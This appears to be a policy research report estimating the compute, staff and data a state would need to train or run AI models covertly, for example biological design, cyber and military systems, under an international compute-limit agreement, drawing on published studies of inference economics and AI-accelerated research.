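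Training ESMC 6B took less than a quarter of the compute used for ESM3, yet Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that a structure-prediction system built on ESMC 6B outperforms other models on tests of how proteins bind to one another. To decide whether to publish the weights, Biohub tested how much the models helped with specific tasks relevant to misuse and compared them with similar tools that were already public. It did not use a compute threshold.

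Data can also substitute for scale. Basecamp Research trained models on its own collection of DNA sequences and on the public dataset behind Evo 2. It found that performance improved with model size under a power law, with an exponent of 0.058 for its own data and 0.047 for the public data. If the loss follows that law exactly, a developer using the public data would have to make a model 17 times larger to get the improvement that a tenfold increase gives with the private data. The company has a commercial interest in the value of its data, but it is plausible that better data can reduce the need for scale, and inspectors who only count chips would not see that advantage.

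Some researchers judge a tool's danger by what it can do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that rated 13 of 57 leading tools as high concern and another 15 as needing individual follow-up. Since Halstead found only three models above 10^23 FLOP, most of the 13 were probably below that threshold, though the two counts may come from different dates. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) calls compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk. It adds that experts do not yet agree even on which capabilities of biological tools to worry about.

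*AI and biosecurity* (2024) gives compute a larger role. It argues that only a narrow set of advanced biological models needs oversight, and that regulation should focus at first on models trained with very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations. That is more than 40 times the compute used for Evo 2. That threshold would exempt almost all academic work but be of little use against a state that wanted to repeat or moderately exceed what biologists have already published.

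### General models in cyber operations

The most capable cyber systems of 2026, by contrast, are general models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic's Mythos, a general frontier model, reached serious offensive capability after experts had warned for years that such models were approaching it. To find a flaw in software, a model must read code, understand documentation and plan a long series of steps, and general training develops these same abilities. A developer who trained a model only for cyber operations would have to reproduce much of that training.

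Public evidence does not show how much compute a specialised model could save. The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 compared general models with one another, so they do not show what a purely cyber model could do with the same compute. The closest parallel is Cursor's programming model, Composer 2. Cursor did most of the model's training but still started from a general model, which suggests that specialisation adds to general training rather than replacing it.

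If so, the compute needed for a forbidden cyber capability depends mainly on how far the best downloadable model is from it. GLM-5.2 lags the frontier by about four months on cyber tests, and Kimi K3 lags it by up to 5.3 months on the Epoch index. If the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, these lags correspond to a 2.3- to 3-fold gap in effective compute.

Kimi K3's failure to achieve the most serious outcome in the Chrome test suggests that a gap of that size can still matter a great deal. To close a threefold gap by training a new model, a state would need three times the open model's effective compute. For example, if the open model took 10^25 FLOP, the state could use 8,700 H100-equivalents for 100 days. It might need fewer chips if it could close the gap through post-training alone, but it would also need chips to run the finished model against many targets.

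Limits on hidden chips therefore offer some protection against a new cyber capability, but only if the parties also stop publishing stronger models. If they kept publishing and the four-month lag held, a state could download a model with today's best cyber capabilities by spring 2027, without using any training compute.

### Military systems and simulation

Armed forces and their suppliers rarely publish how much compute they use to train AI systems, and many of the details are classified. Civilian systems that do similar work give a rough estimate, though a military version might need much more compute to cope with bad weather, damaged sensors or an enemy trying to deceive it.

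The nearest civilian equivalent to target recognition is software that identifies objects in photographs. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015 that engineers still use as a component of larger systems, performs about 3.8 billion multiplications and additions to process one image. Its developers trained it on 1.28 million photographs, each shown about 120 times. Counting multiplications and additions separately, and assuming that training on an image takes three times the compute of processing it, gives a total of about 3.5×10^18 FLOP. A system that took 100,000 times as much would still need only about 100 chips for 100 days, and labelled images of military equipment are probably scarcer than compute.

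Drone autonomy can take even less compute. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in Nature that their system Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Swift learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which took 50 minutes on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. Running at its full 32-bit speed, the card could have performed about 10^17 FLOP in that time. Swift flew a course that its developers had measured in advance, so it was far from a weapon that could operate in a war. But training a system with a million times as much compute would still take only about 29 chips for 100 days.

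Games provide a better record of how much compute simulated training takes when the task involves long-term planning. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in 2019, learned by playing against itself. OpenAI estimated that its training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7×10^22 FLOP. OpenAI changed the system repeatedly during the ten months of training. Training a new version from scratch with the final design took only about 150 petaflop/s-days and produced a stronger player. A state that can copy a finished design may therefore need about a fifth of the compute that its inventors used.

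Totals like these may also leave out the computation needed to run the simulator, much of which ordinary processors can do. An agreement that registered only AI chips would not cover those processors. A war is also harder to simulate than a video game, and a system trained in an inaccurate simulator may fail in the field. The training totals therefore show that a lack of chips is unlikely to be the obstacle, but not that the resulting systems would work.

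Decision-support software summarises intelligence, compares plans or recommends actions to commanders. If it relies on a general language model, the figures for general models apply, including the much smaller figures for improving a model the state already has. Simpler programs that rank or schedule may need no AI chips.

### Narrow systems as a gap in compute-based agreements

There is a strong case against relying on compute to detect the training of biological models. Even if inspectors could reliably find every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, Evo 2 needs a site only one-fifteenth that size. If they lowered their target to 29 chips, the number corresponding to the old US threshold, they would have to check many thousands of sites that look ordinary from outside. In 2023, *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* cited the models' small size as a reason why restricting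 compute would not work, along with the difficulty of regulating so many non-commercial developers.

Supporters of compute limits can reply that hidden chips add little when the systems are already public, since a state that secretly trained its own copy would break the agreement and gain almost nothing. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, software and training data, so a state can use it without training anything. Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3% of the biological models they catalogued had any safeguards, and Halstead notes that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives open weights and low compute needs as reasons why safeguards are hard to enforce.

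This reply is weaker for systems that nobody has published. A few hundred chips and a private dataset might produce a biological model that no other state has, and if the test is whether a capability is dangerous regardless of what others have, a small advantage could be enough. But the model would be only one input, since its predictions would still have to work in a laboratory. Halstead emphasises that biological attacks were already possible without AI, so what matters is how much a tool adds to that risk. When he wrote, in about 2024, no one had published an assessment that measured this.

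Narrow systems, such as protein models and racing drones, also matter less to an agreement than general models because they cannot carry out AI research or help build better language models. Their advantages are confined to one field, where an opponent may have a specific defence. The parties therefore have a reason to base their limit on hidden chips on general models and deal with narrow ones separately. Similarly, *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that a compute threshold should trigger closer examination rather than serve as the final measure of risk.

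For biology, the separate rules could apply at other points. Halstead recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities and require gene-synthesis companies to screen their orders. Both measures would work regardless of how many chips a developer used. But they are better suited to controlling private users than governments, since a state could make its own DNA and keep its results secret. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing such weapons, but it has no inspectorate to check compliance.

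Military systems are harder to cover with other rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. It rates verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after the same five years. A state could train such a weapon with too few chips for a rival to find, and the rival would have little chance of inspecting the finished weapon. Parties to an agreement on general AI would probably have to accept that it could not prevent secret work on autonomous weapons, and keep any defences they would have needed without it.

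## Estimates of the compute needed to run a covert model

A narrow system such as a protein model can do its whole job on a few chips, but a general model often has to run in thousands of copies at once before it gives its owner much of an advantage. If a state secretly trained a model that could do a programmer's work but had chips for only ten copies, it would gain the work of roughly ten programmers.

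The number of copies of a model that a state needs to run depends on the purpose. Automated research needs many, because most ideas fail and each one has to be tested. Mass cyber operations need at least one copy for each target, and economic use needs one for each worker the model assists or replaces. But a state that wants a single weapon design, or one carefully tested war plan, might need only a few hundred chips for a few weeks.

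### From chips to agents

To run a model, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts about 2 FLOP per token (fragment of text) for each active weight. Active weights are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many recent models are a small part of the total. A chip's output is therefore:

tokens per second = peak speed × utilisation / (2 × active weights)

A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token. At 20% utilisation, an H100-equivalent performs 2×10^14 FLOP per second, enough to process 1,000 tokens. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could process 10 million tokens a second. If each agent (a copy of the model working through a task on its own) writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run 200,000 agents at once.

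DeepSeek's public service provides a check on the 20% utilization figure. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips over 24 hours in February 2025. The service generated 168 billion tokens and received 608 billion, 56% of which matched text it had already processed and stored. DeepSeek's models use 37 billion active weights per token, so generating the output and processing the rest of the input works out to 20% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput.

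However, much of that work went into reading. Each chip wrote about 1,070 tokens a second, whereas the formula gives 2,700 if the chips only write. At the same efficiency, a chip running a model with 100 billion active weights would write about 400 tokens a second, which would reduce the estimate from 200,000 agents to about 80,000. Even 80,000 may be too high, because DeepSeek's users each received only 20–22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), and faster output is less efficient.

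### Memory limits

Before a chip can do the arithmetic, it has to read the weights from memory. In Erdil's simplest case, one chip handles a batch of b requests together:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory's speed in bytes per second, and C the chip's arithmetic speed. The first term is the time to read the weights, which is the same however many requests the chip processes at once. The second is the time for arithmetic, which grows with that number. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the two times are equal at about 300 requests. A chip serving one request at a time would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

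Memory also has to hold the inactive weights. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and does not fit on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A state with fewer chips than that could not run even one copy at a normal speed.

Long inputs take up the rest of the memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token an agent has read in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Quilici and colleagues replayed real programming sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Eight B300 chips could cache about 43 million tokens and handled 384 sessions at once. Eight B200s could cache 22 million, and the comparable test used 196 sessions. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the weights take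 up the same space on both, so it has about twice as much left for sessions.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a similar test with shorter inputs, averaging about 27,000 tokens. The test measures how many programming agents a system can serve at a minimum speed. NVIDIA reports that, at 30 tokens a second, its GB300 serves 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 serves 1.4.

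The table converts these results to 10,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, counting each Blackwell chip (B200, B300 or GB300) as 2.5 H100s.

| Basis | Active weights | Agents or requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, at 50 tokens a second | 100 billion | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek's service, H800, at about 21 tokens a second | 37 billion | 510,000 |
| AA-AgentPerf, GB300, at 30 tokens a second | 49 billion | 230,000 |
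| AA-AgentPerf, H200, at 30 tokens a second | 49 billion | 14,000 |
| AgentX, B300 | 49 billion | 190,000 |
| AgentX, B200 | 49 billion | 98,000 |

In the AA-AgentPerf results, the same number of H100-equivalents supports 16 times as many agents on GB300s as on H200s. The true gap is probably smaller, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that they may have more room for improvement. Still, a limit on hidden chips expressed in H100-equivalents would allow many more agents on GB300s than on H200s. Inspectors who wanted to limit the number of agents would also have to count memory.

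Software makes a large difference even on the same chip. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip, with short inputs. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74 per chip in a later test with longer inputs and a required speed of 50 tokens a second for each user. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a covert programme could easily get far fewer agents from its chips than the formula predicts.

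Agents can also run faster, but the same chips can then run far fewer of them. In one setup that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per chip from 5,900 to 200. Dean calculated that future chips equal to 100,000 H100s in arithmetic speed could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion weights at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The larger number is doubtful because his calculation considers only memory, and that many copies would need about four times the chips' peak 16-bit speed. At 20% utilisation, the formula gives about 22,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

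### More compute for each task

A state can also use its chips to give each task more compute. With a larger token budget, a model can reason for longer, try more approaches and check its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its narrow cyber tasks rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

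AISI found that larger token budgets, like reinforcement learning, bring roughly log-linear gains, so small improvements on hard tasks become very expensive. But *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets* puts the average cost of an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens at only about $10, and the maximum at $60. At 1,000 tokens a second, one chip would take about 14 hours to process 50 million tokens.

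AISI also tested seven models on longer attacks, including the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. By the formula, 10,000 chips could run about 8,600 attempts a day at 100 million tokens each.

Better models made a larger difference. At 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A 59% improvement would have taken GPT-4o only to 2.7 steps, so a state with an old model could not close an 18-month gap on this task just by using ten times as many tokens.

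Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. He acknowledges that many methods of using more inference compute stop helping well before that point, and that the gains are largest where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

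If each task took ten times as many tokens, the 10,000-chip cluster would complete a tenth as many tasks. Ord argues that needing more compute per task makes stolen and open-weight models less valuable, since whoever obtains the weights still has to pay to run them. He expects running a stolen model at the scale on which companies use leading models to cost much more than training it would have.

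The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a single question. Ord notes that a developer could use trillions of tokens on one answer, as many as it used in training, before its total compute rose appreciably. By the formula, 1,000 chips could generate a trillion tokens for one problem in 12 days, which is 10,000 times the largest budget in the network test. At 50 tokens a second, a single line of reasoning could reach only about 50 million tokens in that time, so the work would have to be split into about 20,000 parallel attempts. This would suit a search for a software flaw, where the model can test each candidate, but would help much less with a war plan, which nobody can test in advance.

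### What compliant states run openly

The 20,000 to 280,000 chips that a state might hide would equal 2% to 33% of the roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to serve customers at the end of 2025. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. At the same ratio of workers to chips, 20,000 hidden chips would support a few hundred thousand.

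Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. The formula implies that 10,000 hidden chips could process about 26 trillion tokens a month, or 5% of Google's total with 0.3% as many chips. This is partly because Google also uses its chips for training, video and recommendations, whereas a covert programme could devote all its chips to one model.

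Compliant states could also redirect chips from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If a covert fleet began attacking computer networks, its targets could move some of this compute to defence and soon run many more agents than the attacker. But those agents would use permitted models, and their greater numbers might not make up for their inability to find some flaws that the forbidden model could.

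### Whether running the model is the main limit

A state that trains its own model from scratch can normally run many copies of it on the same chips, because training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token and running takes about 2. The chips needed to run the model therefore do not usually decide how much such a state gains by cheating, contrary to what Ord's argument suggests. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100-equivalents. By the formula, these could then run 580,000 agents with 100 billion active weights, or about 41,000 at the rate measured on H200s.

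The argument is much stronger for a state that steals a model, downloads one or improves a permitted one. Such a state needs little or no training compute, so the number of hidden chips mainly limits how widely it can use the model. The next table shows how many chips it would need for four purposes, both at the formula's rate of 20 agents per H100-equivalent and at the rate of 1.4 measured on H200s. The number of agents for each purpose is invented for illustration.

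| Purpose | Agents at once | Chips at 20 agents each | Chips at 1.4 agents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few designs or plans | 1,000 | 50 | 710 |
| A research laboratory | 10,000 | 500 | 7,100 |
| Mass cyber operations | 100,000 | 5,000 | 71,000 |
| Economic use across a country | 10 million | 500,000 | 7.1 million |

A hidden stock of 20,000 to 280,000 chips is too small for economic use on this scale at either rate. Such use would also be hard to keep secret, because millions of people would be working with the model. An agreement can therefore largely prevent a state from gaining an economic advantage through hidden chips, even if inspectors miss many of them.

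The compute needed for mass cyber operations falls within the range. A state with recent chips could run 100,000 agents on the smallest stock in the range, but with H200s it would need more than three times as many chips. Running automated researchers takes few chips, but their experiments also need compute, which may run out first.

Inference compute hardly limits a state that needs only a few designs or plans from a model. A site with 710 chips would be too small for satellite searches to find reliably. Ord points out that developers can spread inference across locations much more easily than training, so finding large data centres is a weaker check on running models than on training them. If one such design would be enough to change the strategic position, the parties cannot rely on limiting hidden chips and have to prevent the state from obtaining the model.

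All these figures count agents, and nobody knows how many agents equal one human worker. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* says the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured. If an agent needs ten attempts to finish a task that a person completes in one, the number of chips needed for a given amount of work rises tenfold.

### Dividing hidden chips between training and use

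Chips that are running a model cannot train its successor at the same time. DeepSeek eases this conflict by moving chips from its public service to research and training at night, when fewer people use the service. A covert fleet of agents would work around the clock, so there would be no quiet period in which to move its chips to training.

Suppose a state has 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents for one year and wants to train a new model with 10^26 FLOP. Training would take 145 days on all the chips at 40% utilisation, not counting experiments. For the remaining 220 days, the state could run 400,000 agents on the new model according to the formula, but only 28,000 at the rate measured on H200s.

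Alternatively, the state could run a permitted model on half the chips from the start. This would give it 200,000 agents, but training the new model on the other half would take 290 days, leaving only 75 days to use it. Both plans provide 88 million agent-days over the year, but the new model provides all of them in the first plan and only about a third in the second.

The first plan is better if only the new model can do what the state wants, but it produces nothing before day 145. If inspectors found the chips on day 100, they would stop the first plan before the state had run any agents on the new model. Under the second plan, the state would already have had 100 days of work from 200,000 agents.

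## Evidence on research compute, staff and data

A state with 20,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 145 days if its engineers already knew exactly what to run. Developers usually learn that by experiment. They compare designs by training small models, generate and filter synthetic training data, do trial runs at increasing scale, and abandon models that perform poorly. A covert programme would need compute for all this work, as well as people to direct it and data to train on.

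### How much compute goes into final runs

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on the final training runs of the models it released. The estimate is based on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, which date from September 2024 and so include a projection for the end of the year. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million altogether. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

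Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. The last two columns of the table apply each company's ratio to a programme whose final run takes 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

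| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Chips to do everything in 100 days | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 300,000 | 4.1 years |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 240,000 | 3.2 years |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 130,000 | 1.8 years |

Dean's forecast that final runs would take a fifth of a leading company's compute gave a figure of 145,000 chips. Using OpenAI's ratio instead doubles that figure. Both shares measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs because chips sit idle between trials and while engineers fix errors. Spending is the better guide to the size of a hidden stock, since a state has to hide idle chips as carefully as busy ones.

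Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments. If they can, final runs should take a larger share of their compute than of the leaders'. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is very uncertain. All three companies also developed several models and did long-term research, so a state that wanted only one model could probably manage with less than the table suggests.

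### Compute and labour as substitutes

A state short of chips might try to compensate with more or better researchers, who could choose their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out a model of how far this could work:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. F combines compute and labour into a single measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant.

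The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labour can replace compute within F. If compute and labour have equal weight, the formula is:

F = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of compute and labour, and then gets ten times the labour. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times its old level. Unlimited labour could only double research effort, because compute would limit it. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and adding labour can raise effort without limit. The table gives research effort as a multiple of the starting level.

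| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Same labour, 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labour and compute are easy to substitute, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern across 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated σ at 2.58.

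Whitfill and Wu got a very different estimate of σ, −0.10, when they measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to frontier scale. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even as each FLOP became cheaper. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

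Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the frontier-experiment estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of experiments constant. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still lists the division of research spending between people, experiments and running AI among the biggest unknowns.

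Other models use intermediate assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a square-root rule, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI had roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. Under this rule, a state with equally good staff and models would progress about 15% as fast as OpenAI if it had 20,000 chips, and about 57% as fast if it had 280,000.

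How much a state could learn from covert compute depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. In a year, 20,000 chips supply about 2.5×10^26 FLOP. After a final run of 10^26, the state would have enough left for one full-size trial, or for 150 trials at a hundredth of the size. Those 150 trials may be plenty if their results hold at larger scales. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and may learn to do it better. But some methods help only in large runs, and a project that tested everything at small scale could reject them.

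### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on what AI labour adds to research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

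METR's public analysis used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a program can usually grade, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

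METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottlenecks to progress.

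Outsiders cannot check that last finding, because Anthropic removed the details of possible bottlenecks and its estimates of algorithmic progress from the published version. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. The published assessment therefore does not show how much extra research compute Anthropic used, the figure a government would most need to judge a covert project with few chips.

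Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration because METR had ruled out training compute as a cause but not research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half.

Doubling the pace of AI progress may also take much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute also drives capability, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, she guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times the labour. The company's staff informally report about twelve times.

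With equal weights on labour and compute and σ = 1, a covert project with a hundredth of a company's research compute would raise its research effort from 10% to about 32% of the company's if automation gave it ten times the labour. If the company automated its research to the same extent, the project's effort would fall back to 10% of the company's.

### AI researchers and the chips they need

A state with few AI experts might still find AI labour very useful. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that training human researchers takes years, and that building more compute for artificial ones is quicker and cheaper. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work largely on its own in March 2026, and 26% by August. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions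 of top researchers. If that developer had as much compute as OpenAI, the same ratio would give a state with 20,000 chips the equivalent of more than 20,000 top researchers.

But AI agents doing research run on the same chips as their experiments. Running 10,000 agents would take 500 to 7,100 H100-equivalents, depending on the hardware. A state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have one or two left for each agent's experiments. By comparison, if OpenAI has 3,000 human researchers (a number chosen for illustration), each has about 280 chips. The covert project would have many ideas but could test very few of them. Using agents would therefore reduce its need for staff but increase its need for research compute.

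More labour also cannot shorten a training run much. Chan and colleagues note that frontier runs can take three months or more, although a project could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched, but see signs that it is rising. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that, once AI did all the research, better AI would add labour faster than ideas became harder to find. If nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. They acknowledge that a shortage of compute for experiments might prevent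 this. A covert project would face that shortage sooner than a large company.

### Skilled people and secrecy

METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. A covert programme would therefore need researchers who have run large training jobs. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College improved an existing model with a technical team of no more than 36, while leading companies employ thousands of researchers. A state training a new model would probably need a team somewhere between these sizes.

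Past secret programmes varied just as widely in size. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. South Africa's bomb factory had about 100 staff when it opened in 1981 and 300 when the government cancelled the programme in 1989. A breakdown at the plant that enriched the factory's uranium stopped production for almost two years.

Each additional person could reveal the project, but governments cannot count on this happening soon. The Soviet Union's largest biological weapons organisation employed tens of thousands of people and operated for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described it. By contrast, at least three people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union before the first bomb test. These cases are too different to use for estimating a rate of leaks per employee. Using AI for some of the work would reduce the number of people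 who know about a project, but the experts still needed might attract attention if they stopped publishing or left their jobs.

Secrecy also slows research. Members of a covert project can read published papers, but they cannot ask outside colleagues why an experiment failed or easily hire someone who has just solved the same problem. Denain and Wu list both rumours and publications as ways that ideas reach companies behind the frontier. No one has measured how much such contact speeds up research, so it is not possible to estimate how many months isolation would add or how many extra chips would make up for it.

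### Training data and practice environments

Public text is enough to train a model well behind the frontier, but may not be enough for a better one. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly rely on practice environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring of a model's attempts. A state can build these in secret for mathematics, programming and AI research, because a computer can check the results. In biology, checking the results may require slow and expensive laboratory work.

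A covert project also has no customers. Companies learn from users' requests which tasks their models fail at, and they train on some of the exchanges. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies disclose how much of their work serving customers feeds back into training. A state could make up for part of the missing user data by distilling a lawful company's model, but the company might notice the traffic.

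Data may be a smaller obstacle than these difficulties suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. A state that could copy those advances would need less new data.

### Spare chips and power

Hidden chips wear out, and a state may be unable to replace them. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faulty chip memory. If each interruption had required a new chip, the annual loss would have been about 9%. At that rate, a stock of 20,000 chips would shrink to about 12,500 in five years. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a restart often fixes such faults. Losing chips would delay a covert project during a long halt, but better training methods could easily offset this. If methods improved even 1.3-fold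 a year, the remaining chips would still do more effective training each year than the full stock did at the start.

A lack of power would rarely stop a small project. A stock of 20,000 H100s draws about 20 megawatts, which any industrial state can supply, so the main risk is that someone notices the site. Experiments are easier to hide than a final training run because separate trials do not need fast connections between them. A state could do much of its research at sites too small for satellite searches to find reliably, so adding research compute would not make a programme proportionally easier to detect.

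### Whether small projects are harmless

There is a reasonable case that a project with 20,000 chips poses little threat. If it split its compute between experiments and final training runs as OpenAI does, it would need about four years to produce one model of 10^26 FLOP. If labour cannot replace frontier-sized experiments, hiring more researchers or automating their work would hardly help. The project would also have less data and fewer experienced people than a company, and nobody outside to learn from. On this view, the parties could tolerate several times as many hidden chips as the final run alone requires.

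The opposing argument is that these limits apply mainly to a project that has to discover its own methods, and that AI and other people's research are removing them. A cheater can already get much of what it needs from published papers, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, of a highly capable AI researcher trained in the near future. If a state with a complete recipe could devote half its compute to the final run, it could train a 10^26 FLOP model within a year on about 16,000 chips, compared with 83,000 at OpenAI's ratio. If AI did most of the routine work, the state might also need only a few dozen people.

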